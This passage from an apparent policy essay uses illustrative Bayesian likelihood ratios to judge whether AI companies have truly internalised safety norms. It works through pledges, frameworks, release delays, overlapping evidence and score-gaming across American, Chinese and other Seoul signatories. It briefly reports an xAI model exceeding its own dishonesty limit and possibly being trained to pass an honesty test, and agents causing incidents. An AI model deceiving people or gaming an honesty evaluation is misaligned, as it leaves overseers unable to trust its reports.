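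An internalised norm may go unmentioned for years because nobody breaks it, so silence from peers matters mainly after a known breach. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue that once actors increasingly question whether a norm is valid, breaches spread and other actors stop denouncing them. Silence after a breach could therefore be an early sign of decay.

A delay ranks near the top of the scale only if the company chose it. In 2026 OpenAI initially gave its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government had asked it to.

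### From indicators to odds

A likelihood ratio puts a number on how much one piece of evidence should count. It is the same calculation that process tracing uses to compare two explanations of a government's decision:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{internalisation})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{cheap endorsement})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way and should not change the odds. A ratio above 1 favours internalisation, and one below 1 favours superficial endorsement. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the ratio gives the odds after it.

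All the numbers in this example are illustrative. No study has estimated them.

| Act | Chance if internalised | Chance if cheap endorsement | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a pledge | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Publishes a framework | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Weakens a rule under competition | 24% | 80% | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Delays a release at real cost | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |

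Suppose an analyst starts with even odds, or 1, that a company has internalised a norm. The company signs a pledge, publishes a framework, and then weakens one of its rules when competitors catch up. The odds become

$$1 \times 1.1 \times 1.5 \times 0.3 = 0.495$$

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.495 / 1.495, or 33%. The signature and the framework had raised the probability from 50% to 62%, and the weakened rule more than reversed that increase.

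If the company later delays a release at real cost, the odds rise to 0.495 × 4, or 1.98, and the probability to 66%. This one delay outweighs the weakened rule, which may seem generous. An analyst who thinks the delay was partly good publicity might give it a ratio of 2 and get about 50%. A more sceptical analyst who started at 20% and kept the ratio of 4 would get 33%. The calculation doesn't settle such disagreements, but it shows whether the analysts disagree about the delay or about the starting probability.

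The last column of the table shows why easy promises are still worth tracking. Publishing a framework is weak evidence of internalisation because most insincere companies would do it too, but failing to publish one is fairly strong evidence against it because almost every sincere company would have published one. An analyst should use this column only if the company had an occasion to act. If a company's models have never come near a threshold, it has had no reason to delay anything, so the lack of a delay should leave the odds unchanged.

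The calculation also compares only two explanations. A company might delay a release because a dangerous product would be bad for business, as Semafor suggested of OpenAI. Suppose all three explanations start out equally likely, and a delay has the same 40% probability under commercial caution as under internalisation. A delay then raises the probability of internalisation only from 33% to 44%. It is strong evidence against endorsement in name only but can't separate principle from commercial caution, so the analyst would need a case in which those two motives would lead to different decisions.

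### Why overlapping evidence counts for less

Multiplying likelihood ratios as if the evidence were independent can produce unwarranted confidence. Suppose a company publishes a good framework, METR finds that it contains most of the elements on METR's list of common elements, SaferAI grades it well, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praise it. An analyst who gave each of these four facts a ratio of 1.5 would get 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, and move from 50% to 84%, even though all four facts concern the same framework.

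But all three graders read the same document. Once we know that it is good, their approval is likely whether or not the company means to follow it. If approval is equally likely in both cases, it adds nothing, and the correct probability is 60%. The general rule for two pieces of evidence, with $H_1$ for internalisation and $H_2$ for cheap endorsement, is

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H_1)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H_2)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H_1)}{P(E_1 \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H_2)}$$

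The second ratio has to account for what the analyst already knows. In the worked example, 1.5 is correct only if it is the ratio for publishing a framework among companies that have already signed. Companies that signed at Seoul had promised a framework, so their ratio might well differ from the ratio for companies in general.

Similarly, the ratio of 4 has to apply specifically to a delay by a company that has recently weakened its rules. Such a company may have a reputation to repair, which would make an insincere delay more likely and the ratio smaller. But no rule now obliges it to wait, which would make the delay stronger evidence. Overlap between indicators doesn't always weaken the evidence, but an analyst has to consider it each time.

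A simple precaution is to treat everything graders derive from a company's documents as one item with one ratio. Evidence from different companies needs the same care. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed their training in the summer of 2026 after their agents caused incidents, so the two slowdowns are not independent signs that a norm is spreading through the industry.

### One norm in three groups of companies

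The best norm to try the combined test on is publishing a safety framework and following it before releasing a model, because that norm has the longest record. The evidence differs so much between companies that a single verdict for all 20 Seoul signatories would be misleading.

The leading American companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) have all published frameworks, but we can no longer learn much about them from that. Three published theirs before the Seoul summit, and California law now requires large developers to have one, so the likelihood ratio for publishing a framework is close to 1.

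Their records of following the frameworks vary. The best single piece of evidence is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply costly safeguards without knowing whether its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI followed its rule on critical cyber capabilities with Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's compliance deserves a somewhat lower ratio, because California law already required large developers to follow their own frameworks. The difference should be small, since a fine of up to $1 million is small next to the cost of delaying a leading model.

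However, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with safeguards that arguably fell short of its framework, and Google's handling of Deep Think is still disputed. xAI has the weakest record, since its framework was late and one of its models was well above the company's own limit for dishonesty. Meta has no comparable public case in either direction.

Publishing a framework has therefore become normal among these five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that they will follow a framework when doing so delays them by weeks or causes customers some inconvenience, but no company has shown that it would accept a much longer delay. The evidence is weakest for peer pressure, because the five rarely challenge one another by name.

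The Chinese companies Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax all signed the commitments, Zhipu at Seoul and the other two later. None of them appeared among METR's published frameworks in December 2025. With the illustrative ratios, a signature and no framework give odds of 1.1 × 0.25 = 0.275, or a probability of 22%.

That is probably too harsh, because the ratio of 0.25 rests on the assumption that a sincere company would almost certainly publish. Chinese developers already submit to government assessments before release and may see less reason to explain themselves to the public. If half of sincere Chinese companies and 70% of insincere ones would publish nothing, the ratio becomes 0.71 and the probability 44%. Not publishing is then weak evidence of what the companies believe, though it still shows that they had not adopted the norm of publishing a framework.

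A company without a framework can't be judged on whether it keeps to one. The Future of Life Institute noted in December 2025 that leaders at several companies, including Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had begun to speak more explicitly about existential risks, but without concrete plans as a result. Z.ai also scores almost the same as Alibaba, which never signed, so its signature has had no visible effect. Pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities, with results that outsiders could see, would change this assessment more than a framework alone.

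**Other signatories.** Seven of the remaining 12 have published a framework. The other five include IBM and Samsung. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. An analyst has to read each document before counting it, because a count based on titles would include Samsung's framework even though it covers a different kind of risk from the one Samsung promised to address.

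Most of these 12 have probably had few occasions to choose between keeping to a threshold and releasing a model, because fewer of them compete to build the most capable models. They are like the landmine treaty members that never had any mines. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, yet METR found no published framework from it. Mistral may have given a framework to the EU regulator alone, but that would still break its promise at Seoul to publish it.

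### When companies perform for the score

An indicator can lose value once companies know that somebody is using it. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to put reputational pressure on companies, which is a sensible aim, but a company can improve its marks by changing its conduct or, more easily, its documents.

A company's score on the index can rise even as reviewers criticize how it handles its commitments. Seven companies appeared in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which scored 2.64, 2.10, 1.76 and 1.06 in 2025. All four scores were higher in 2026, Anthropic's only slightly and Meta's by about a quarter of a point. Yet Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that reviewers for the later edition accused these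 same four companies of "moving the goalposts" on their commitments to pause.

This doesn't prove gaming, because the criteria changed between the editions and a company can improve its testing while weakening its promise to stop. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers, which seems like real progress. But anyone who used the overall score to track the norm of halting would have concluded that the norm was getting stronger.

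Some cases are harder to interpret. SaferAI helped G42 with the framework that SaferAI later ranked third, so G42 may have learned good risk management or what the grader wanted, and probably some of both. xAI's later model scored 49% on an honesty test with a limit of 50%, and xAI may have made the model more honest or trained it for that test. Only a more honest model should also do better on similar tests the company hasn't seen, so running one would be an easy way to find out.

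Fixed criteria are the usual first remedy. They stop a grader from changing the standard without saying so, and they measure each company against the promise, whereas rankings measure it against its competitors. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index between December 2025 and July 2026, but xAI's fall would have lifted Meta one place even if Meta had changed nothing. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe research by Towns and Rumelili suggesting that fixed benchmarks tend to encourage compliance, while relative rankings are more likely to provoke disputes.

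A fixed rule must also specify which version of the company's policy applies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. If a company amends a threshold while it is testing a model, an analyst who reads only the latest version will find perfect compliance. The fair standard is the version in force when testing began, with any later amendment recorded separately as a tightening or a loosening.

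Companies can most easily prepare for criteria that are fixed and public. Evaluators can keep a stable core of questions for comparisons over time and add some that they don't announce in advance. They can also use private data, such as training schedules, internal test results and messages about whether to release a model. A company would find it difficult to fake all of these for an evaluator who works inside it for months. But readers then have to trust the evaluator. Publishing the questions and a yes or no answer to each, without the underlying documents, would reduce that problem without exposing secrets.

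Costly indicators are partly protected against gaming because they are expensive to fake. If a company stops training for three months only to impress its critics, the pause is still real. The company's insincerity matters for predicting what it will do when the critics lose interest, but the insincerity may not last. Risse and Sikkink found that governments usually begin to adopt human rights norms for instrumental reasons, and that some later keep them out of belief. In their example, the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos made concessions for tactical reasons, and Corazon Aquino's government took the norms seriously after democracy returned. That change required new leaders, so a company's choice of its next chief executive might be worth watching too.

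Analysts can also fool themselves by deciding after an event that they had expected it. To prevent this, they can write down likelihood ratios beforehand. For example, before OpenAI publishes its rewritten framework, an analyst might predict that it will keep its rule on critical capabilities, with no exception for what rivals do, with a probability of 70% if OpenAI has internalised the norm and 35% if it hasn't. If OpenAI keeps the rule, the likelihood ratio is 2. If it adds an exception or drops the rule, the ratio is 30/65, or about 0.46. An analyst who worries that OpenAI might read the forecast and act on it can leave a dated copy with a third party and publish it after the framework appears.
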